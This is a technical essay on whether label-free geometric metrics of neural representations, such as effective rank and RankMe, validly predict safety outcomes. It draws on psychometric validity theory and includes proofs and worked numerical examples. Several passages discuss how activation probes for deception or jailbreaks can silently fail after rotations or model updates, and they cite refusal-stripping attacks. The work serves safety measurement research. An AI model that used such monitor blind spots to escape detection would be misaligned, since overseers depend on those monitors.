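# Construct validity of label-free metrics of representation quality

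## Representations, safety outcomes and the meaning of validity

A label-free metric of representation quality is a number that researchers compute from a neural network and a set of inputs, without the correct answers to any task. Most such metrics summarise the geometry of the network's internal activations. Effective rank is a soft count of the directions that the activations fill. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface, possibly curved, near which the activations lie. Anisotropy is the degree to which they spread unevenly across directions. Fisher information belongs in the same family but concerns sensitivity. It is a matrix that describes how fast a model's output distribution changes when its weights, inputs or activations change slightly. These metrics save the work of writing and checking an answer key, and developers cite them as evidence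 that a change to a model improved its representations and, by extension, its safety.

How far these metrics can be relied on depends on their construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept its users take it to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers have debated it since the 1950s. Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they rely on indirect signs. Machine-learning researchers now have the same problem with "good representations".

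### From activations to a spectrum

A network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer's output is the network's representation of the input at that layer. It is a vector with d entries, where d is several thousand in a large language model. Language models also split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate vector for every token at every layer, so a 200-token prompt in a 40-layer model yields 8,000 vectors. Getting one vector per prompt therefore requires a choice, for instance taking the last token's vector at layer 20 or averaging over all the tokens.

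Stacking the vectors for N inputs as rows gives the N by d matrix X. Subtract from each column its mean, and write X̃ for the result. The covariance matrix is then

C = X̃ᵀX̃ / N,

a d by d table whose entry in row j and column k records how far coordinates j and k vary together. For any direction v of length one, vᵀCv is the variance of the representations along v. The eigenvectors of C are the principal directions: the one with the most variance, then the one with the most variance among all directions perpendicular to it, and so on down. The matching eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along those directions, and this list is the spectrum. (Some metrics start from the singular values of X instead. If the data are centred, each eigenvalue is a squared singular value divided by N, so the two lists carry the same information, but a formula that normalises them will give different answers.)

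A toy case shows what the spectrum leaves out. Take four inputs with the two-dimensional representations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Their spectrum is 9 and 1, so the first direction holds 90% of the variance. Now suppose that the inputs are sentences, and that the true ones are exactly those with a positive second coordinate. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on representations to test whether some property can be read from them. It computes w·x + b and answers yes if the result is positive. Here w = (0, 1) and b = 0 get every sentence right, using the direction with a tenth of the variance. Divide all the second coordinates by ten and the spectrum becomes 9 and 0.01, which any soft count of directions will put very close to one, and the same probe still makes no mistakes. (With real data there is a limit to this. Noise of a fixed size, such as rounding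 error, will drown a small direction before it drowns a large one.)

Rotating the four original points by 90 degrees has the opposite effect. The spectrum stays at 9 and 1, because rotation never changes a spectrum. A probe refitted to the rotated points still classifies all four sentences correctly, but the original probe, kept frozen, gets only two right, no better than chance. This difference matters a lot to a developer who relies on a probe trained before a model update, and no function of the spectrum alone can detect it.

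A label-free metric is calculated without an answer key, but human judgement and labels can still influence the result. Researchers choose the inputs, the layer and the token position. The representations of a thousand near-duplicate prompts will vary along few directions in almost any model. If half the prompts are in English and half in Chinese, the leading direction may well separate the two languages. A set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests reflects a human judgement about harm, even though no label appears in the formula. Labels also influence the result if a researcher tries the metric at every layer and reports the layer where it agreed best with accuracy, because accuracy is calculated from the answer key.

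### The outcomes at stake

The simplest outcome a metric might forecast is task accuracy, the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right. Accuracy can be measured on the model's own answers or on the answers a probe reads from its representations, and the two can differ because a probe sometimes recovers a correct answer that the model fails to give.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a property of interest, such as deception or cheating on a task, from a model's activations or from the reasoning it writes before its answer. A monitor of activations is often a linear probe, while a monitor of written reasoning is a person or a second model. A probe may find something in the activations that the written reasoning omits, or miss something that the reasoning includes, so evidence about one kind of monitoring does not necessarily apply to the other. Geometric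 metrics describe activations, so a claim that they bear on written reasoning needs further evidence connecting the two.

Researchers usually score a monitor by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the property than to a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't account for how rare the property is, so it can make a monitor look better than it would be in practice. For example, a monitor with an AUROC of about 0.98 might catch 90% of bad cases while raising a false alarm on 5% of good ones. If one case in a thousand is bad, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real.

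Robustness is how well a behaviour survives a stated disturbance. The disturbance might be adversarial input (text or images designed to make the model fail), further training, or quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. The term means little unless both the behaviour and the disturbance are specified. A model whose accuracy survives quantization may still lose its refusals after brief further training, and there is no general reason to expect one metric to predict both outcomes.

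Researchers often test whether a metric tracks any of these outcomes by comparing rankings. Spearman correlation (ρ) is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σδ²/(n(n² − 1)), where δ is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Suppose a metric ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and accuracy ranks the same models 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Then Σδ² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. With so few models, a correlation this high may be due to chance. Eight of the 120 possible orderings agree with the metric's ranking at least this well, so a random ordering would do so one time in fifteen.

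### What psychologists meant by validity

Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), after both had served on an American Psychological Association committee that had to decide what test publishers should investigate. Their worked example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That coefficient and a description of the study are enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because the correlation could have another explanation, such as academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that the test also correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Anxiety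 fits this pattern much better than ambition does.

Cronbach and Meehl called the web of laws that ties a construct to observable things and other constructs a nomological network. Without one there is nothing to validate, because no result could count against the claim. People who hold different networks also cannot validate a test for each other. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence will convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. "Representation quality" seems to have the same problem. An engineer who uses it to mean that linear probes can read many properties will welcome activations that fill more directions. A colleague who uses it to mean that the network has discarded irrelevant detail may see the same change as a bad sign.

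Two of Cronbach and Meehl's sources of evidence suit label-free metrics unusually well. One is mathematical analysis of the scoring rule. Psychologists had scored "empathy" by how well a judge predicted another person's questionnaire answers, until algebraic analysis showed that the score mixed in several other attributes of the judge. A metric of representations is entirely a scoring rule, so the same kind of analysis can go much further. The other source is the effect of coaching, and training a network to score well on a metric is a fairly literal form of coaching. Borrowing a distinction from the psychometrician Gulliksen, Cronbach and Meehl argue that a test keeps its claim to measure intellectual functioning if coaching improves schoolwork along with test scores, but has poor validity if only the scores rise.

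Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even among psychologists, few have ever quantified a nomological network as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown.

Four years after Cronbach and Meehl, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, specified which correlations a valid test should show. Convergent validity requires that independent methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity requires that measures of different traits disagree to the extent that the traits differ, so a test can fail by correlating too highly with a measure of a different trait. Test scores reflect the method of measurement as well as the trait. To separate the two, Campbell and Fiske measure several traits by several methods and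 put all the correlations in one matrix. For example, courtesy measured by method 1 should correlate more with courtesy measured by method 2 than with honesty measured by either method.

The data they collected mostly failed. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The results depended more on the method of measurement than on the trait being measured.

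Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as reliability, and reserve validity for agreement between very different ones. Effective rank and stable rank (the sum of squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) can both be computed from the same matrix X, so if these geometric metrics rise together, their agreement is evidence of reliability rather than validity. By this standard, evidence of validity has to come from a source other than the spectrum, such as probes or behaviour.

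### Reliability and predictive validity of a metric

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement when the thing it measures has not changed. A basic check for a representation metric such as effective rank is to split 2,000 prompts at random into two halves and compute the metric on each half for two models. If effective rank differs by 15 between halves for the same model but by only 10 between the models, the evidence is too weak to rank them.

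A metric can give consistent results across samples and still be wrong. Suppose a researcher uses 500 inputs with representations of 4,096 entries. After centring, at most 499 eigenvalues can be above zero, so no count of directions from that spectrum can exceed 499, whatever the network. Fresh samples of 500 may agree very closely, but they all have the same limit.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a measurement forecasts a separately measured outcome. One could compute a metric on twenty models at full precision, quantize them all, record how much accuracy each loses, and report ρ between the metric and the accuracy loss. A strong correlation would make the metric useful for picking models to quantize, but it would not explain why the metric predicts the loss. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer cares about a worker's score on a block test only because it predicts job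 performance. A developer can treat the metric the same way as long as new models resemble the original twenty. Applying it to a new architecture or training method requires some idea of what it measures.

Model size is the obvious alternative explanation for a correlation between a representation metric and a safety outcome. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) fitted statistical models of underlying abilities to results from a public leaderboard. Standard factor analysis, a method borrowed from human intelligence testing, produced a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for the number of parameters. If a representation metric also grows with size, it will correlate with almost anything that larger models do better. Studies of predictive validity should therefore at least compare models of equal size.

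### Validity in machine learning

These ideas reached machine learning largely through work on fairness. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argued that many harms from automated systems come from a mismatch between a concept and the quantity used to measure it. Their clearest example is software that American health systems used to find the patients who would gain most from extra care. It predicted future costs and treated them as a proxy for need, so even perfect predictions of cost could misjudge need. Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected for extra care were Black.

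Jacobs and Wallach pair test–retest reliability with seven aspects of construct validity. Besides convergent, discriminant and predictive validity, they ask whether the scores look plausible (face validity), whether the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else (content validity), whether it supports established hypotheses about the concept, and what consequences its use has. They also warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure gives false reassurance. For example, two crime-risk scores will correlate well if both treat arrests as crimes.

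By 2025 the scheme was also in use for language models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to the use of one language model to grade another's answers. Still, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that construct validity has received little attention in AI evaluation.

The largest empirical test so far concerns benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to formatting, and computed the Spearman correlation between model rankings for every remaining pair. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they then took up Campbell and Fiske's question about method, asking whether two benchmarks rank models alike because they share a concept or a score format (multiple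 choice, free text with exact matching, or free text that a language model grades). Both helped to predict the correlation, but the regression coefficient for format (0.275) was about twice that for concept (0.138). When they coded format only as "graded by a language model or not", its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

This result calls for some caution because the concepts are broad labels that Desai and colleagues themselves assigned, and a weak correlation between two safety benchmarks may mean only that "safety" covers several things. Their analysis also does not remove a general ability factor. But these objections do not easily explain the case of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias whose accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. BBQ's questions describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is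 that the text does not give enough information, and a model that reasons poorly will get them wrong whether or not it is biased. If a benchmark with an answer key and a stated purpose can measure something other than what it was meant to, a metric with no answer key deserves at least the same scrutiny.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns discriminant validity into a statistical test. An algorithm passes if its expected error is lower for every acceptable proxy of its target than for a quantity it should not predict. In an admissions example, the test established discriminant validity with respect to gender but not with respect to race. A failure is inconclusive, because the test guards against false passes and may miss real ones. The test was built for yes-or-no predictions, so a representation metric would need an adapted version, which could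 compare how well the metric predicts robustness to quantization with how well it predicts parameter count.

### Does validity belong to the test or to the interpretation?

Psychologists have never agreed on what validity is a property of. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that it belongs to the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, not to the test itself. Validity is a matter of degree, as his *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) had already stressed, and new findings can raise or lower it. A measure can be too narrow for its concept or pick up variation from something else, and Messick held that every assessment does both to some extent. The social consequences of using a test also count as evidence about validity.

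In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden thought this had made a simple idea complicated. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Correlations may be evidence of that, but they do not make a test valid.

On a causal account of validity, a metric measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the metric. Representation quality may not be a single attribute. If the phrase is shorthand for a dozen separate properties, some of which conflict, then no number measures it, however well the number correlates with accuracy. Narrower attributes meet the conditions more easily. For example, the distribution of variance over directions exists, and differences in it cause differences in effective rank. But holding a lighter to a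 thermometer's bulb raises the reading without warming the room, and a training method that raises a metric may likewise leave the underlying attribute unchanged.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, regard the two accounts as complementary, with one about what exists and the other about how to justify an inference. They follow the second for practical work on machine-learning benchmarks. On this account, a score and a set of assumptions should together imply the conclusion. The researcher states the intended conclusion, lists the assumptions, gathers evidence for and against each, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. This approach seems more usable for metrics of representations, because people draw such different conclusions from the same number. For example, an adequate sample and a correct formula are nearly enough to show that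 a set of prompts fills fewer directions at layer 20 than it did before an update. If a researcher also concludes from this that the updated model will be easier to jailbreak, nearly all of the support has to come from the assumptions.

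## The argument from a better score to a safer model

Four premises carry the inference from a geometric score to a claim about safety:

1. The number measures the geometric property that its name suggests.
2. That property tracks information that a simple reader, such as a linear probe, can use.
3. The usable information includes what safety depends on, for example whether a request is harmful.
4. The link between score and safety survives the intervention that changed the score.

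Researchers seldom state all four, but they do draw the conclusion. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studies an attack that strips refusals from a small language model, and reports that varied refusal openings "can raise stable ranks of gradients and activation changes, making refusals harder to remove". *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) links adversarial vulnerability in image classifiers to low effective dimension, and concludes that its findings "highlight representation dimensionality as a component of model safety". *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) similarly uses Fisher information to explain how fine-tuning erodes safety training.

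Other researchers associate more dimensions with less safety. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) treats a higher effective rank after fine-tuning on harmful examples as a sign of "potential degradation in safety alignment", and Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, argue for projecting representations onto fewer dimensions to make some jailbreaks harder. These papers compute their scores from different matrices, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but "more dimensions are safer" is not yet a single claim.

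### The case for each premise and against it

Measurement looks like the safest step because these metrics are explicit formulas, but problems tend to come from what goes into the matrix. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) introduced the score of that name, the effective rank computed from singular values, for image encoders and found that 25,600 images gave a highly accurate estimate. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) subtracted a base model's activations from those of its safety-trained version and counted the components needed to hold 95% of the squared total. Nakamura also calls this count effective rank, though it uses a threshold rather than the entropy used in RankMe. Three correct calculations for Llama-3.1-8B give different counts because they measure different things. The obvious procedure, which gives the trained model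 its chat template (the markers that wrap a user's message) and the base model raw text, yields about 46 components. With the same template for both models the count falls to 12, and subtracting the mean first raises it to about 78.

A test can also be too weak for the property it is supposed to check. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) trains encoders with a penalty called SIGReg that pushes representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, which has equal variance in every direction. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) optimised batches of 256 vectors to minimise this penalty while confining them to 32 of 64 dimensions. The statistical test behind SIGReg still accepted 90% of those batches as isotropic.

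Garrido and colleagues make the best case that a better score indicates more usable information. They trained 110 models with five methods and found that choosing training settings by RankMe instead of labelled ImageNet results lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. They also say that high rank is necessary but not sufficient, and that RankMe should be used only to compare runs of the same method. Even the sign of the relationship between rank and performance is in some doubt, because *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) associates a lower effective dimension in the final layer with better generalisation, and leaves the reason as an open theoretical question.

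Activations can contain information relevant to safety. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained linear probes on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.976 for toxicity and 0.974 for jailbreaking, but only 0.791 for harmful content. However, a score computed from the whole spectrum may reflect something other than this information. In a synthetic test, Lee and Kondor mixed eight dimensions of relevant information with up to 56 dimensions of nuisance variation. When they kept only the directions of greatest variance, accuracy on a relevant concept fell from 0.996 to 0.573. When they instead kept the directions that a set of trained probes relied on, accuracy was 0.991.

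A probe may also read information that the model does not use. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, appends extra coordinates to a representation and has the output layer ignore them. This changes compression and probe results but leaves every prediction the same. For instance, adding a coordinate of pure noise to two uncorrelated coordinates raises the effective rank from 2 to 3 if all three have the same variance. Measuring the safety information itself would be more direct. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) does this by testing whether text monitors and an activation probe can predict that a model's eventual response will be safe.

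The most useful evidence for the claim that the link survives an intervention comes from tracking a score and an outcome through training. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tracked a similarity score in Qwen3-8B. As the score rose from 0.060 to 0.24, the success rate of attacks from the HarmBench test set fell from 24.2% to 15.1%. Late in training, the score fell back to 0.196 and attack success rose to 17.8%, which counts against the explanation that both simply drifted with training time. The reversal does not rule out a common cause, such as overfitting, in which case raising the score directly might not improve safety. For example, if varied refusal openings raise stable rank and separately make refusals harder to remove, then raising stable rank in some other way may have no effect on refusals. In a small test network, Nakamura found that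 two runs trained to the same score could differ greatly in robustness.

### Whitening raises the score and leaves the probe where it was

Three short proofs show how much of this gap no amount of careful measurement can close. Take centred representations whose covariance C has no zero eigenvalues, and replace each vector x with

z = C^(−1/2) x.

This is whitening. The new covariance is C^(−1/2) C C^(−1/2) = I, so all d eigenvalues equal 1 and every score that rewards an even spectrum reaches its maximum. Now take any linear probe w and set w′ = C^(1/2) w. For every input,

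w′·z = wᵀ C^(1/2) C^(−1/2) x = w·x.

The bias b does not change. Whitening is invertible, so each probe on z also has a counterpart on x. The same linear classifiers are therefore available on both representations, so the best accuracy an unregularised probe can achieve is the same on both.

For example, the toy points (±3, ±1) have a spectrum of 9 and 1. Their effective rank is 1.38, their stable rank is 1.11, and their RankMe, which normalises the singular values, is 1.75. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, which moves the points to (±1, ±1) and raises all three scores to 2. A probe with weights (3, 2) on the whitened points gives the same outputs, 5, 1, −1 and −5, as a probe with weights (1, 2) on the original points.

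*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common quantities by the transformations that preserve them. Every invertible affine map (an invertible linear map plus a shift) preserves exact rank. Generally, only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling preserve effective rank, intrinsic dimension and the cosine between two directions. A probe's accuracy can therefore stay the same under a much larger set of transformations than the scores that are supposed to predict it.

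Such maps are more than a mathematical curiosity. In the attention mechanism of a transformer, one can multiply the query weights by an invertible matrix Λ and the key weights by its inverse transpose. The products of queries and keys stay the same, and so does the model's output, but the cosines among the keys change. Yao and colleagues conclude that such a cosine describes one set of weights rather than the function they compute. Lee and Kondor prove a converse for the last layer: if two models produce identical output scores, and their representations and output matrices fill all d dimensions, an invertible affine map must relate their representations. Since that map can stretch directions unequally, two models with identical behaviour could have very different effective ranks. (A given architecture may not be able to realise every such map.)

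Training may also leave open which of many linearly related representations a model learns. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting the representation of one part of an input from that of another. *Social-JEPA* (2026) notes that when the prediction error is zero, any invertible linear transformation of the representation leaves the loss unchanged, so separately trained models can learn representations that differ by such a transformation. LeJEPA adds a penalty partly to remove this kind of freedom.

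### No label-free score can rank representations for every task

Suppose eight sentences cover every combination of language, topic and truth, each of which takes two values. Representation A encodes language as ±1 in one coordinate and topic as ±1 in another. Representation B encodes only truth, as ±1 in a single coordinate.

| | Effective rank (covariance spectrum) | Best accuracy on language | Best accuracy on truth |
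|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| B | 1 | 50% | 100% |

The 50% figures hold for every kind of probe, because A puts one true and one false sentence at each of its four positions, and B mixes the two languages in the same way. A should therefore rank higher for language and B for truth. Any score computed from the activations alone ranks the pair the same way for both tasks, so it is wrong about at least one of them, and a tie is wrong about both. Adding a more sophisticated geometric term to the score cannot change this.

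A label-free metric needs some assumption about which tasks matter. Averaging over all tasks can't justify the score, because if every possible binary labelling of the inputs were equally likely, a probe's expected accuracy on unseen inputs would be exactly one half for any representation.

### Rotation and the frozen probe

In the toy case, a 90-degree rotation ruined a frozen probe but left the spectrum unchanged. To see why, replace each x with Qx, where Q is a rotation matrix. The covariance C becomes QCQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. Inner products also stay the same, because (Qx)·(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = x·y, and so do lengths, distances and cosines, which depend only on inner products. Estimates of intrinsic dimension based on distances between neighbours therefore do not change either. But the frozen probe now computes w·Qx = (Qᵀw)·x, which is equivalent to applying the inverse rotation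 to its weight vector and keeping the original data.

With the same points and the same probe, w = (0, 1), errors begin when the rotation exceeds about 18.4 degrees. A rotation by an angle θ gives the point (3, −1) a score of 3 sin θ − cos θ, which should be negative but becomes positive once tan θ exceeds 1/3. At 20 degrees the probe misclassifies two of the four points, and at 180 degrees it misclassifies all four. It would still classify the whitened points (±1, ±1) correctly after a rotation of almost 45 degrees, so an even spectrum does give this frozen probe some protection.

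If the map is known, there is no need to refit the probe. Yao and colleagues show that when x becomes Ax, the probe w should become A^(−T)w, which is Qw for a rotation Q. Lee and Kondor tested the same principle on quadratic probes. Over 20 random affine maps, transported probes reproduced their old scores with a maximum error of about 10⁻¹¹. A probe restricted to 50 terms chosen in the old coordinates did far worse than guessing the average. Measurements are needed to determine how far ordinary model updates rotate the directions that safety probes rely on.

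### Regularised probes, natural tasks and collapse

Defenders of geometric scores have good replies. The most important is that most people fit probes on limited data and penalise large weights. A ridge probe, for example, minimises squared error plus α‖w‖². Yao and colleagues note that under this penalty the equivalence holds only for distance-preserving linear maps, so whitening can change the result. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* that the penalty is hard to avoid because real encoders concentrate variance in few directions, which makes unpenalised fits unstable.

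Balestriero and LeCun turn this into an argument for isotropy. They compare two representations with the same column span and the same total variance, one of them with equal eigenvalues. Their first lemma states that under a ridge penalty there is always some task for which the uneven representation gives the more biased probe. In the four-point example, a ridge probe recovers a fraction Nλ/(Nλ + α) of a signal that lies along a direction with variance λ. Let N = 4 and α = 4, and compare eigenvalues of 9 and 1 with 5 and 5:

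| Signal lies along | Fraction recovered, eigenvalues 9 and 1 | Fraction recovered, eigenvalues 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First direction | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Second direction | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Isotropy helps the task that depends on the weak direction and slightly hurts the other task. Das and Chaudhari therefore object that the argument holds only for the worst case over tasks.

Without a penalty, an uneven spectrum does increase the total variance of the probe's coefficients (the second lemma), from 0.10 to 0.28 in the example with unit noise. But unpenalised least squares makes identical predictions on the training inputs from either representation, because the two share a column span. The practical benefit of good conditioning therefore has to come from penalties, rounding error or slow optimisation, and its size depends on the details of the fit.

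A second reply is that nobody asks a probe to learn random labels. This is fair, and it explains how RankMe can work on photographs of animals and cars, but it also weakens the case for isotropy as a universal target. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) traces LeJEPA's isotropic target to an assumption that downstream tasks favour no direction, and derives other shapes from other assumptions. Das and Chaudhari have some evidence that certain shapes suit natural images better. An isotropic Gaussian requires a vector's length to be independent of its direction. When they stopped enforcing that independence, probe accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 79.98% to 81.00%.

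The reply from collapse is the hardest to dispute. If two inputs have the same representation, no probe can separate them on any task. Garrido and colleagues use the Eckart–Young theorem to extend this point to partial collapse. The rank of a linear probe's predictions is at most one more than the rank of its input, and predictions of rank R have a squared error of at least the sum of the label matrix's squared singular values beyond the R largest. With 1,000 equally common classes and representations of rank 10, the squared error is at least 98.9% of the sum of the squared label entries. They also cite Cover's theorem, by which random labels become easier to separate as dimensions increase. A linear probe can fit 8 of the 16 possible two-class labellings of four distinct points on a line, 14 if the points lie in a plane with no three on a line, and all 16 if they don't all lie in one plane.

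Both results have limits. Squared error is a stricter standard than accuracy. If 1,000 classes are placed around a circle, a linear probe will pick the right one every time, provided that the noise is smaller than the gaps between them. The theorems also concern exact rank, and RankMe is only a smooth approximation of it. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a RankMe of 1.76, while 1, 1 and 0 give 2, although the first set has the higher rank.

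### Which claims remain empirical

The proofs are counterexamples, so they refute only unrestricted claims. A higher spectral score does not by itself imply that more information is linearly decodable, and no label-free score can rank models by their value for every purpose. A developer also cannot infer from unchanged geometry that last month's deception probe still works.

More modest claims could still hold. One is that, among checkpoints of a single training run, with the same prompts and layer, a sharp fall in RankMe comes before a fall in the AUROC of a refitted jailbreak probe with a fixed penalty. This claim specifies the score, the probe, the outcome and the kind of change, so labelled data could refute it. Sharp falls also seem more likely to be informative than modest rises. A fall may mean that the representation has lost distinctions between inputs, which no later probe can restore,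 whereas a rise may only reflect rescaling or added noise.

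## Effective rank and other measures of the spectrum

A sharp fall in a spectral score is a useful warning only if the score responds to the directions that were lost, and this depends on how its formula weights strong and weak directions. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed the most common formula for signal processing, where engineers often look for the parameter values at which a matrix loses rank. Ordinary rank is awkward for this because it takes only whole-number values, and a trace of noise is enough to restore it to its maximum. Their replacement starts from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of any matrix A. Divide each one by the sum of them all to get shares p₁, p₂, …, and then compute

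erank(A) = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

The sum (with its minus sign) is the Shannon entropy of the shares, and the exponential turns it into a count. The effective rank is exactly 5 if five singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and close to 1 if one singular value is much larger than the others. It never exceeds the ordinary rank. Roy and Vetterli's example is a 4 by 4 matrix with ones on the diagonal and correlations of ρ or ρ² everywhere else. Its rank is 4 for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1, but its effective rank falls from 4 at ρ = 0 to 3.08 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.49 at ρ = 0.9.

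The definition of effective rank applies to any matrix. It gives RankMe when applied to X and a different number when applied to the covariance matrix, so it is safest to use "effective rank" only for the covariance version.

### One spectrum, several counts

Let pₖ now be the share of total variance along the k-th principal direction, λₖ/Σλ. The participation ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals 1/Σpₖ². For centred data, stable rank is Σλ/λ₁, or 1/p₁. In self-supervised learning, this quantity is also called NESum (normalised eigenvalue sum).

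Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, derives all three from the Rényi entropies, a family that includes Shannon's. The count of order q is

n_q = (Σ pₖ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

At q = 2, this count is the participation ratio. As q approaches 1 it becomes the effective rank, and as q goes to infinity it becomes 1/p₁, the stable rank. *Information-Theoretic Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (Kuznetsov, Butakov and colleagues, 2026) places ordinary rank in the same family, at order 0, where every nonzero eigenvalue counts equally. Raising the order gives the largest eigenvalues more influence and never increases the count.

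For example, the eigenvalues 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 sum to 1 and have an entropy of 0.168, so their effective rank is exp(0.168), or 1.18. Their participation ratio is 1/(0.97² + 3 × 0.01²), or 1.06, and their stable rank is 1/0.97, or 1.03. RankMe uses the square roots of the eigenvalues, which are 0.985 and three values of 0.1. Dividing these by their sum gives shares of 0.767 and three of 0.078, and the exponential of the shares' entropy is 2.23. The last column of the table gives the same measures for a longer spectrum that decays more smoothly.

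| Measure | Rényi order | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Effective rank | 1 | 1.18 | 180 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 1.06 | 34 |
| Stable rank (NESum) | ∞ | 1.03 | 7.5 |
| RankMe | 1, but of the singular values | 2.23 | 787 |

RankMe is a count of order 1, but it is computed from the singular values instead of the variances, which are their squares. In the short example, the first direction has 97 times the variance of each of the others but less than 10 times the singular value. RankMe therefore gives the weak directions much more weight than a count based on variances does. In the long example, the same activations have 180 or 787 dimensions, depending on the measure.

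The choice of order can also reverse a comparison. Suppose model A has half its variance in one direction and the other half spread evenly over 50 more, while model B has its variance spread evenly over four directions. A has an effective rank of 14.1, a participation ratio of 3.9 and a stable rank of 2, while all three measures equal 4 for B. A is therefore "higher-dimensional" than B by effective rank but lower-dimensional by the other two measures.

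### Means, noise, samples and width

Centring can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose that representations have variance 1 in each of four directions, around a mean that lies 9.8 units from the origin. Without centring, XᵀX/N has eigenvalues 97, 1, 1 and 1, because the squared length of the mean adds to the variance along its direction. These are the eigenvalues from the short example, and they give an effective rank of 1.18. After centring, the effective rank is 4. A linear probe with a bias term can fully cancel a shared offset, so the low figure does not indicate what the probe can read. Neither Roy and Vetterli's definition nor the RankMe formula includes centring.

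Del Giudice notes that one can also compute these counts from the correlation matrix, which rescales every variable to the same variance. If the four coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, rescaling raises the effective rank from 1.18 to 4. It also makes the effective rank depend on the choice of coordinates, which using the covariance matrix avoids.

Del Giudice stresses that these counts describe the data as a whole and do not distinguish signal from noise. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.1 to each coordinate of the short example nearly doubles its effective rank, to 2.24, although it makes the representations less informative.

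Small samples have the opposite effect: they make the counts too low, because the eigenvalues of a sample are more spread out than those of the population. The error is largest when the true spectrum is nearly even. For isotropic Gaussian data in d dimensions, the participation ratio of N samples is close to Nd/(N + d). With 4,096 dimensions, a sample of 4,096 gives about 2,048, half the true value, and 25,600 samples give only about 3,530. Del Giudice recommends shrinkage methods, which pull the sample eigenvalues back towards each other. *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026) uses a simpler adjustment, dividing the logarithm of the effective rank by the logarithm of the smaller of N and d. This puts scores on a common scale from 0 to 1 but does not remove the bias.

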